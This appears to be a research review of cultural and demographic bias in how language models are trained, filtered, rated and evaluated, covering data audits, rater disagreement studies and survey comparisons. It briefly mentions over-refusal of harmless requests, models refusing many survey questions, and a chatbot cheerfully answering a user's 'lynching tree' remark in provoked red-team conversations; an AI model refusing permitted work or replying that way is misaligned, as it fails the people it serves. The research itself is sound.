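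These values describe a choice among seven categories, but the shares in the table depend only on the distinction between cultural and not cultural, on which people may agree more often. However, every prompt in this check came from Aya, so it provides little evidence about web pages or mathematics. In a second check, the model tagged items from four benchmarks, each devoted to one kind of cultural content, and chose the expected category for 68% to 100% of them. The model's instructions contained examples from the same four benchmarks, which weakens this result.

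A good deal of random error would not erase the gap between 65% and 12%, but it might erase the one between 12% and 18%. Systematic error is a greater concern. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the tagging model may be inaccurate for poorly documented regions. It could miss an allusion to a Wolof proverb, for example, and such errors would make the audit undercount cultures that are scarce in the data.

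### A training test with the tags

Sahu and colleagues then used the tags in training. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages, producing 3.1 million examples, and tried two ways to make better use of the cultural examples.

They first fine-tuned a finished chatbot, the small multilingual model Tiny Aya Global, on the 15% of examples that had a cultural tag. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, from 70.8%, on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if conduct in a short story is acceptable in a given country. It fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, which tests knowledge of everyday life in different countries, and by 5 points on mathematics.

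The second method kept all the examples and added the tags before every reply but after only half of the prompts, so the model had to learn to supply them itself. Sahu and colleagues trained the version of Tiny Aya that had only been pretrained, once with the tags and once without. The tags raised accuracy from 65.4% to 73.4% on NormAd and from 41.3% to 47.3% on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes, but lowered it by a percentage point on BLEnD.

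This pattern fits the distinction between rules and facts. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the tags make cultural content more explicit without adding any. The tags may help a model recognise when a local norm applies, but they cannot supply missing facts, such as what people in Algeria eat for breakfast. Translated English prompts are also a poor source of such facts.

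The 8-point gain is also fragile. It comes from a single training run, tested in many languages without step-by-step reasoning. With English questions the gain was under 3 points, and when the models reasoned before answering, the tagged version scored about 4 points lower than the untagged one. The tags named each example's subject, task and place as well as its cultural category, so it's unclear from this experiment which of them helped. On BBQ, the improved model still scored 20 points below the finished chatbot.

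### What filters take out

Before pretraining, developers use programs to discard crawled web pages that seem offensive or badly written. Some of these programs discard English written by certain people far more often than English written by others.

The best-documented case is C4, an English web collection used to train Google's T5 model. Its makers deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the collection before and after this step, using a program that guesses the dialect of a text. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Much of the discarded text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% were mainly about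 sexual topics, and others dealt with medicine, science or law.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later examined 12 pretraining collections for African American Language, their term for the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. By their count, it made up 0.11% of C4's pages without the word list and 0.07% with it, so the list worsened a shortage that already existed. Across the collections, the share ranged from 0.0009% in one that keeps only educational pages to 0.18% in a lightly filtered one.

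Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, which score a page's language, toxicity or quality instead of looking for single words. Thirteen were more likely to remove pages in African American Language than pages in White Mainstream English. Most of them treated transcripts of ordinary conversation better than song lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are rare online. The researchers therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

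The dialect figures in both audits depend on one classifier, which was trained on tweets and census data. Deas and colleagues showed three native speakers texts that the classifier had labelled African American, and the speakers found features of the dialect in at most 45% of them. The figure was only 23% for the texts it had labelled with most confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The rate of 42% therefore applies to pages that the classifier labelled African American, and the rate for pages that Black Americans wrote could be higher or lower.

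Quality filters may disadvantage writers by class as well as race. A typical filter is trained to distinguish Wikipedia articles, books and news from ordinary web pages, then keeps the pages that most resemble the first group. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter used for OpenAI's GPT-3 and applied it to new American texts. The filter favoured writers from cities and from areas with better-educated residents, larger schools and more expensive homes.

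Different filters disadvantage different people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) examined web sentences and pages that named people of known gender and origin. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, while a quality filter removed 33% and 45% respectively. A developer who replaces one filter with another may therefore change which group loses more mentions.

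Text that mentions a group can be flagged when training data are filtered and again when a chatbot is in use, because many chatbots run with guardrails, which are models that check messages and replies. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails on sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Alibaba's guardrail flagged mentions of East Asia unusually often, even though the company is Chinese.

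Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of those that a guardrail had flagged. This is weak evidence about the usual rate of mistakes, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students also cannot represent the views of the groups in question. Unlike the dialect audits, which examine sentences that a group may have written, this study examines sentences about a group.

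A later behaviour correction may work poorly for a group whose ordinary speech is rare in the training data. Dodge and colleagues point out that a word can be an insult from one speaker and friendly from another. If the training data contain such a word mainly in hostile text, the model has few examples from which to learn the difference, and a few thousand ratings may not make up for the gap.

### Who rates the replies

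Audits of text can start from the text itself, but information about the people who supply ratings comes almost entirely from the companies that hire them. The fullest accounts are several years old. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Anthropic's main 2022 paper on human feedback describes crowdworkers who were largely based in the United States.

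Many of the InstructGPT raters were Asian, which complicates the common view that American raters teach chatbots American manners. But they worked in English and followed instructions that OpenAI had written, so their ratings mixed their own judgements with the company's, and a table of nationalities doesn't show how much each contributed. A pool of 40 people is also too small to represent any country.

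Later documents say less about raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed three years of papers and technical reports on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. These documents usually explained the form of the ratings, such as a choice between two replies, but gave little detail on how the companies selected and trained raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis found recent work particularly opaque about how human feedback was collected. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that companies make strikingly different choices about whom to recruit and how to combine their ratings, and that their reports still often justify those choices only in part or not at all.

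Without such details, outsiders cannot check whether a chatbot behaves in line with the instructions given to its raters. Lambert attributes this to the closed nature of industrial work.

Academic tests are documented only slightly better. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined 29 benchmark papers that involved human annotators and found that 17 gave no demographic information about them. Four mentioned a country or region, which was always the United States, Canada or North America. None gave the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. If a correction and its test both depend on people from one region, a good score does not show that the correction works elsewhere.

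### The language gap in safety research

Safety research has a similar gap. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. They searched the main conferences and workshops on language technology for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", then discarded the 28% that were about something else.

Yong and colleagues counted 6 papers in 2020 that dealt only with English and 1 that covered any other language. In 2024 they counted 118 and 35. They describe a widening gap, and in absolute numbers it grew from 5 papers to 83. But the English-only share fell from 86% to 77%, so research on other languages roughly kept pace, though it started from a single paper.

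Counting a paper as multilingual can also exaggerate how much it reveals about each language. Chinese had the second-most papers, about a tenth as many as English, and most of them covered several languages. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Such a study may show that a safety score is low in Afrikaans, but it rarely has room to investigate whether the cause is a bad translation, an unfamiliar insult or a difference in manners, and the theory predicts a different remedy for each.

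About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while all the papers that covered other languages did. Readers may mistake an unlabelled result about English for one about language models in general.

Company reports have similar gaps. Yong and colleagues found 24 chatbots with a published system report among the highest-ranked on a popular leaderboard. Twenty of these chatbots supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies). Some companies may have done such work without reporting it.

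The review covers one family of conferences, and its search terms would miss papers on offensive language that never use the word "safety". It shows which languages researchers have studied but doesn't measure how badly corrections fail in the others. Because so few researchers have studied most languages, the lack of reported failures in them is not good evidence that corrections work there.

### From presence to learning

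A model may not have learned the cultural content in its training data, even if the share is high. Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural content a model needs, or how much of what it learns in pretraining is later lost. OpenThoughts contains almost no cultural material because its makers wanted to teach reasoning. Training on it might erase a model's knowledge of Ghanaian funerals or leave it intact, and the only way to find out is to test the model before and after.

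Training data can also include a dialect but misrepresent it. Native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognised African American Language were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others were corporate advertisements that imitated the dialect. A model could learn a caricature from such texts, and a larger share of them would make the problem worse. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. Those users may need a model trained to understand them, which does not require it to imitate them.

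Nearly all these counts come from public datasets, while the most widely used chatbots learn from private ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less willing to publish their filters or the results of filtering. They found no mention of filtering harmful text in the DeepSeek-V3 report, for example. An audit of public data cannot show how many judgements, if any, a company has bought from people in places such as Lagos or Lima.

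## Rating studies: whether groups judge the same reply differently

To find out whether populations judge replies by different standards, researchers ask many people of known background to rate the same items in the same language.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user wrote to a chatbot, "let's look for the lynching tree", and it replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 judged the conversation unsafe, 35 judged it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% judged it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote of the whole pool would therefore label the conversation unsafe, but a vote of the White raters alone would not.

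Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often groups disagree. It also doesn't show whether the Black raters were stricter about everything or only about this subject. Answering those questions requires many items and a way to separate the effect of a group from the habits of its individual members.

### DICES, D3 and PRISM

The conversation comes from DICES, a collection of safety ratings for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving undesirable answers (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). One part of the collection has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans of varied age and ethnicity. Most such projects use only three to five raters per conversation, which is too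 few to compare groups.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries for *D3CODE* and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated 40 social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each of the 4,554 comments has ratings from at least three people in every region. People, not chatbots, wrote the comments. The researchers chose half of them because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them, so *D3CODE* contains more disagreement than a random sample of text would.

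*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening message, scored up to four models' replies on a slider, and continued with the model they had scored highest. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The conversations reflect what people want to discuss, but hardly any two participants rated the same reply.

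All three projects worked in English. Their raters in Brazil or India read English well and had signed up for paid online work, so they may resemble American raters more than most of their compatriots do. If so, these studies understate the differences between populations.

### Separating people, items and groups

Someone who dislikes all swearing will give a high score to every comment that contains any. Ordinary regression would treat that person's 40 ratings as 40 independent pieces of evidence about the rater's country. A multilevel model avoids this mistake by including a separate term for each person and each item. In the version used by Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, the rating that person i gives to item j is

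rating(i, j) = b + c(i) + d(i) + u(i) + v(j) + e(i, j)

Here b is the average rating in a reference group, c(i) is a shift shared by everyone from the same culture as person i, and d(i) is the sum of the shifts for that person's age, gender and ethnicity. u(i) measures how much stricter person i is than other people of the same background, and v(j) measures how much worse item j seems to people in general. e(i, j) covers everything else, including carelessness and any personal reaction to item j. The fitting program estimates b and the shifts directly. It treats u, v and e as random draws from bell curves centred on zero, and estimates the variance of each curve. For yes-or-no ratings, a similar sum determines the probability of a "yes".

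In D3, for example, raters from English-speaking countries average about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, and those from mostly Muslim and African countries average about 0.3 higher. Suppose a rater in Cairo is 0.5 points stricter than others from those countries, and a comment is 0.4 points milder than usual. Without demographic effects, the model predicts a rating of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.3. If the actual rating is 2, the remaining 0.7 is e.

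The cultural shift c is the same for every item, so it measures only how strict a culture is in general. If Indians and Americans were equally strict overall but objected to different comments, c would be zero and their disagreement would be included in e.

### How much culture adds

Saakyan and colleagues looked for datasets that recorded both each rater's demographics and their country. Only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified, including D3, PRISM and the larger part of DICES.

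The team then assigned raters to cultural zones, which are groups of countries whose people give similar answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The zones come from a map by political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival (economic and physical security) to an emphasis on self-expression. The map groups countries by values more than geography, so the Philippines belongs to the zone called Latin America.

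Saakyan and colleagues first fitted the model with demographics alone, then added the zones and tested whether the fit improved by more than chance would explain. It did in six of the eight datasets, all except DIVE and NLPositionality.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Unexplained differences between raters removed by adding zones to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | none |
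| CulturalFrames | stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 18.5% |
| PRISM | their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1.1% |
| DICES | provoked chatbot conversations | 119 | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | possible hate speech | 505 | 2.1% (may be chance) |
| D3 | social media comments | 4,309 | 4.8% |
| CREHate | possible hate speech | 1,039 | 1.1% |
| Severity | 66 kinds of harmful content | 1,416 | 3.2% |

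Adding cultural zones to demographics reduced the unexplained differences between raters by 4.6% on average. Zones alone reduced them by 5.1%, about as much as demographics alone (5.2%). Without the CulturalFrames dataset, the averages fall to 2.7% for zones added to demographics and 3.2% for zones alone. CulturalFrames raters judged only images made for their own culture, so the 18.5% reduction in that dataset may partly reflect differences between the images.

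Some of the other results are fragile too. DICES compares only two countries, so any difference in how the researchers recruited Americans and Indians could be mistaken for a cultural difference. In PRISM, the improvement disappeared when Saakyan and colleagues replaced the zones with the four quadrants of the map.

D3 shows the size of the effect most clearly. In its model, stable differences in strictness between people make up about 22% of the variation in ratings. Cultural zones account for about 5% of that 22%, or roughly 1% of the total. Two people chosen at random from the same zone differ in strictness by about 0.7 points on average, while the widest gap between two zones' averages, the African-Islamic and the Confucian, is only 0.5 points.

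This small share makes culture a poor guide to one person's rating, but culture can still matter a good deal to the labels a whole pool of raters produces. Individual differences largely cancel out when many people rate an item, while a shift common to a whole zone does not. Replacing 100 raters from English-speaking countries with 100 from the African-Islamic zone would raise the expected average by 0.3 points, more than twice the typical chance error in an average of 100 ratings.

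Culture may also change how demographics affect ratings. In D3, women's ratings were about 0.3 points higher than men's in English-speaking countries and about 0.3 points lower in the Confucian zone. Saakyan and colleagues found no reliable effect of this kind in the other datasets. They suggest that only D3 had enough ratings, and enough balance of age and gender within each zone, to reveal one.

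### Country, moral values or personal habit

In an earlier analysis of D3, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) attributed 39.5% of the variation in ratings to individual differences, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. The share for individuals was only 22% in Saakyan and colleagues' model, so it depends on how researchers set up the analysis. In both analyses, individual differences explained far more of the variation than geography did.

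The regional differences were small but widespread. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. Average ratings ranged from 1.19 in the Arab countries to 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). Half the raters had received a written definition of "extremely offensive" language, which narrowed the regional gaps but did not close them. This suggests that detailed instructions like those companies give their raters would not remove such differences entirely.

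Davani and colleagues examined whether moral values could explain the differences, using a questionnaire in which each rater answered questions about six moral concerns. Two of these, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination), partly accounted for the gaps between regions. Raters who scored one point above their country's average on care, on a scale from 1 to 5, gave ratings 0.14 points higher. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. The researchers suggest that moral values may be a better basis than demographics for deciding whose standards a model should follow.

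An effect of 0.14 points is small compared with the typical gap of 0.7 points between two people from the same zone, so these values leave most individual differences unexplained. The analysis also provides only weak evidence that individual values matter more than national ones. A country's average care score had a larger estimated effect, 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

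Davani and colleagues sorted the D3 raters into six groups by moral profile instead of region, with mixed results. Members of one group agreed with each other more than people from any region did, but members of another agreed with each other less than with outsiders.

Saakyan and colleagues also cite research from 2025 in which individual raters' behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographics did. This is unsurprising, since a person's earlier ratings show directly how strict that person is. But developers can't observe raters' habits until they have recruited them, and Saakyan and colleagues consider it costly to select people by individual behaviour or values. Country and demographics are therefore more useful for deciding whom to hire.

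Comparing raters by one attribute at a time may miss some differences. Homan and colleagues found that ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects, especially among South Asian and East Asian women, which a model with separate terms for ethnicity and gender would miss. Some combinations contain very few people, though. Only ten of the DICES raters they studied identified as Indigenous, for example, so findings about that group are tentative.

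### Items that only one group finds unsafe

Knowing which items a narrow pool of raters would wrongly pass helps a developer more than knowing how strict each group is overall, so Saakyan and colleagues examined each item separately. They divided raters by the four quadrants of the Inglehart–Welzel map and called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe. One D3 comment called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and slow to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries objected to it, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

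They first estimated H, the probability that a majority of people in a quadrant would judge the item unsafe. The calculation starts by treating every possible level of opposition as equally likely and then updates on the ratings. If all three raters in a quadrant call an item unsafe, H is 94%. If two of the three do, it is 69%, and if only one does, 31%. The score for quadrant q is

score(q) = H(q) × product of (1 − H) over the other quadrants

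and the item counts as sensitive if exactly one quadrant has a score above 0.5. Suppose that only two quadrants have enough raters, and that three out of three object in one and one out of three in the other. The score is then 0.94 × 0.69 = 0.64, so the item counts.

By this test, about 14% of items in DIVE, 13% in DICES, 11% in both D3 and CREHate, and 3% in Severity were sensitive. NLPositionality had only nine usable items, one of which was sensitive. The average over the six datasets was 10.5%.

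Small numbers of raters inflate such figures. Suppose 30% of people in each of two quadrants would call a comment unsafe, so neither quadrant has a majority against it. With three raters per quadrant, the minimum Saakyan and colleagues accepted, chance alone would make the comment count as sensitive about 17% of the time. With 30 raters per quadrant, this would happen about 1% of the time. D3 averages about 30 raters per comment across all four quadrants, and its secular, survival-oriented quadrant had enough suitable raters for only 28% of the comments. On their project page, Saakyan and colleagues point out the low number of ratings per item and quadrant.

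Raising the required score from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the average share of sensitive items from 10.5% to 3.4%, and raising it to 0.9 cut the share to 0.4%. A strict threshold also discards real cases, because two quadrants with three raters each can never produce a score above 0.88. At 0.7, the highest share was 7.5%, in DICES, which has about 52 raters per conversation and only two quadrants. Sensitive items therefore probably exist in appreciable numbers, but the 10% estimate is rough and could well be too high.

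Some of these items may also reflect a group's general strictness more than disagreement about a particular comment. In D3, any rating above "not offensive at all" counted as unsafe, so a group that tends to choose the next rating up will seem to object to many comments. Of the 485 sensitive comments in D3, 289 counted as unsafe only for the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant, which also gave the highest ratings on average.

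The 10% figure also combines the effects of leaving out each quadrant in turn. A pool without the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant would miss those 289 comments, or 6.5% of the usable comments in D3. A pool drawn only from secular, self-expressive countries would miss about 8%.

As in the earlier example with two groups, recruiting the missing raters would not be enough if the developer then took a majority vote. The developer would have to look at each quadrant's verdict separately. But Saakyan and colleagues warn that blocking whatever any quadrant rejects could lead to over-refusal (refusing or hedging on harmless requests) and censorship.

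### Disagreement as signal or noise

Aroyo and colleagues deliberately describe differences between raters as diversity instead of bias, because a model that serves many people may need to account for them. They reject researchers' long-held view that disagreement between raters is a defect in the data.

The D3 ratings partly support both views. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), Davani and colleagues found agreement of 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and about 0.1 between them. People from the same region agreed only slightly more with each other than with people from elsewhere. Careless rating could produce this pattern, but so could strong personal opinions that have little to do with region.

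The multilevel model cannot separate carelessness from sincere reactions to particular comments. In Saakyan and colleagues' analysis of D3, both fall into the leftover term e, which contains 56% of the variation. To separate them, researchers would need the same people to rate the same comments again later. People who contradict their own earlier ratings add noise, while stable disagreement between people reflects real differences of opinion.

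Raters from different regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation than about comments chosen because earlier raters had disagreed on them. This suggests that at least part of the disagreement is real, since careless rating alone would not be concentrated on those subjects.

Poor English is also an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand the comment in about 6% of cases, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Native speakers may notice missing context more often, or people working in a second language may be less willing to admit confusion. Davani and colleagues removed the "did not understand" answers before comparing the groups.

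Quality checks can remove real disagreement along with noise. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or worked unusually fast or slowly. They inspected these raters' answers by hand before excluding 31 people. Without this step, a developer could easily mistake the only member of a minority in a small pool for a careless worker.

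### How the choice of raters changes the preferred chatbot

PRISM shows how these differences could affect the choice of a model. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often participants preferred each one, first overall and then by region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants also varied widely in which of the top ten models they preferred. The subjects discussed may also have contributed, because participants in different regions may have raised different ones, and some models did much better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones.

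The researchers then simulated letting a small group of raters choose one model for everyone. They drew a group at random from the American sample, found the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited the whole sample and particular groups within it. They repeated this many times with representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 made up of only men, only White people or only people aged 45 and over. They did the same for the British sample.

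Smaller groups of raters were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. In the American sample, groups of men chose worse models for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size did. Groups of White raters chose models that were slightly better on average for the whole population than those chosen by representative groups, but worse for non-White people.

No choice of raters could have satisfied everyone. When Americans saw replies from the most widely preferred model alongside three others, they chose that model at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The simulation also only selects among finished models, whereas Ali and colleagues used the ratings they gathered to train new ones.

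### Language models as substitute raters

Ratings from many countries are expensive, so developers might ask a language model to predict them. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on 7,119 items from DICES, CREHate and D3. They trained two small open models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B, on about two thirds of the items. They gave GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash a description of each quadrant's values and asked them to answer as raters from that quadrant.

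The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.67 when half the items are unsafe. The models beat this rule on DICES and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. On D3, they did not beat it for the secular, survival-oriented quadrant and the traditional, self-expressive one, which also had the fewest human ratings to learn from.

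Saakyan and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace human raters from different cultures. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, but those were all small or built for speed, and the two prompted models ran at low reasoning effort. Stronger models might do better. Some of the correct answers were also unreliable because they came from as few as three people, and even new human raters would not have matched them perfectly.

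The team also tried using models for a more modest task, selecting items for people from several cultures to review. They trained the two open models to distinguish 485 sensitive comments in D3 from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma scored 0.72, slightly but significantly above the 0.67 for flagging everything. DeBERTa scored 0.71, but its improvement over 0.67 could be due to chance. In ordinary use, only about one comment in ten would be sensitive, so a larger share of the flagged comments would be false alarms. Models trained on D3 also failed to pick out sensitive items in DICES and CREHate. A developer with a new kind of material would therefore first need ratings from several cultures to train the model that selects items for further rating.

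## Opinion surveys compared with chatbots' answers

Rating studies show that populations judge some replies differently. To find out whose judgements a finished chatbot's answers resemble, researchers give it questions from public opinion surveys and compare its answers with those of each country or group. They do not need to recruit raters, because survey organisations have already questioned large, carefully chosen samples. The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 93,728 people in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). That wave ran from 2017 to 2022, so researchers using it in 2026 compare new models with answers that are four to nine years old.

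### From a survey question to a distance

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked a model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave each answer letter as the next token. They excluded refusals and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%, which makes them directly comparable with survey percentages.

In a question reproduced by Jo, the Pew Research Center asks Americans what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. Suppose a model gives the first answer a probability of 90% and the second 10%.

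| Answer | Americans | Model | Gap between running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 90% | 36.2 points |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34.0% | 10% | 12.2 points |
| A lower priority | 8.2% | 0% | 4.0 points |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | 0% | 0 points |

A running total is the share who chose that answer or one above it. The gaps add up to 52.4 points, or 0.524, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers. This distance measures how much of the model's distribution would have to move, and how many steps, to match the public's. The largest possible distance with four answers is 3, so Santurkar and colleagues would divide by 3 and subtract the result from 1, for a similarity of 0.825. They average the similarities over all the questions.

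This measure takes the order of the answers into account. A model that always chose "a lower priority" would score 0.51, and one that always chose "should not be done" would score 0.21. Under a measure that ignored the order, the two would score almost equally badly. Even a program that picked among the four answers at random would get a high score, 0.71 on this question.

### Early results

Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Every group's answers were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. Most models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers on climate change differ from Republicans'.

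Models with only pretraining gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback came closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. Compared with davinci, a pretrained model, the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.11 lower on similarity to very conservative Americans and 0.06 lower on similarity to very liberal ones. A political shift alone can't explain both drops, and the other cause was probably that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people in every group disagree among themselves.

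These models most resembled groups similar to the raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT, though Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI's commercial models may have had different raters. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly. Almost none of InstructGPT's raters were that old, but the pretrained models had the same weakness, so raters cannot be the whole explanation.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, combines 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose human feedback came mainly from North Americans. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether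 a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%. Among people surveyed, 41% in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose that answer.

Asking questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of the language's speakers. Naming a country did bring them closer to the answers of people there, but the model sometimes relied on stereotypes. About 31% of Russians, and the same share of Americans, said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave that reply a probability of 74%.

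Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This contrasts with the shift among OpenAI's models, so the two studies do not show how much of the Western lean comes from feedback training and how much from pretraining. If most of it comes from pretraining, changing the raters alone may not remove it.

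In 2024, Tao and colleagues used ten questions to place five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt improved the match for over 70% of countries, according to a summary in *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half, so this lean is not limited to American companies' models. Most of the models were small or old by 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in the same half. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites an exception, a study using a different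 questionnaire in which GPT-4 matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four larger models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and 13 countries. They scored the gap between each model's answer and people's answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in the local language | Asked to predict a local person's answer |
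|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

As in 2023, using the local language hardly helped, and it made the Chinese model Qwen slightly worse. Asking for a prediction about a person from the country worked best for every model except Claude, which did equally well when told to answer as such a person. Stating only the user's country had less effect. The improvements were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and small on democracy and trust in institutions.

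These gaps are hard to compare with the scores from 2023, so they can't show how far models have progressed. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per question for each country and type of prompt, and a single answer cannot match a divided population. On the education question, even the best single answer would leave a gap of 0.21. Much of a gap of 0.3 may therefore reflect disagreement among people.

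The better results for predictions suggest that models contain more information about other populations than their ordinary answers show. *The Culture Within* (2026) supports this with evidence from the internal representations of three models. Countries that a model represented similarly tended to have similar survey answers, and the distances between countries' representations matched differences in their survey answers at least as well as geographic distance did.

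### Language skill and speakers' values

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models reflect a population's values better as they improve in its language. If they did, developers could leave the problem to general progress. The study covered English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, using three of Google's Gemma models and three successive OpenAI models. The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic and to write their replies. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, which gave a share in favour for every topic. The researchers then correlated these shares with those from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

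Among Gemma models, greater skill in a language was associated with closer agreement in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relationship was clearly positive only in English, close to zero in Danish and negative in Dutch. With three models per company, this is weak evidence about any one language, but it counts against a general rule that greater skill goes with closer agreement. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on factual questions written by native speakers and found a similar gap, in that fluency in a language often hid poor knowledge of the culture.

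Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether answers in each language were closer to American values than to local ones. Five of the six models leaned towards American values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

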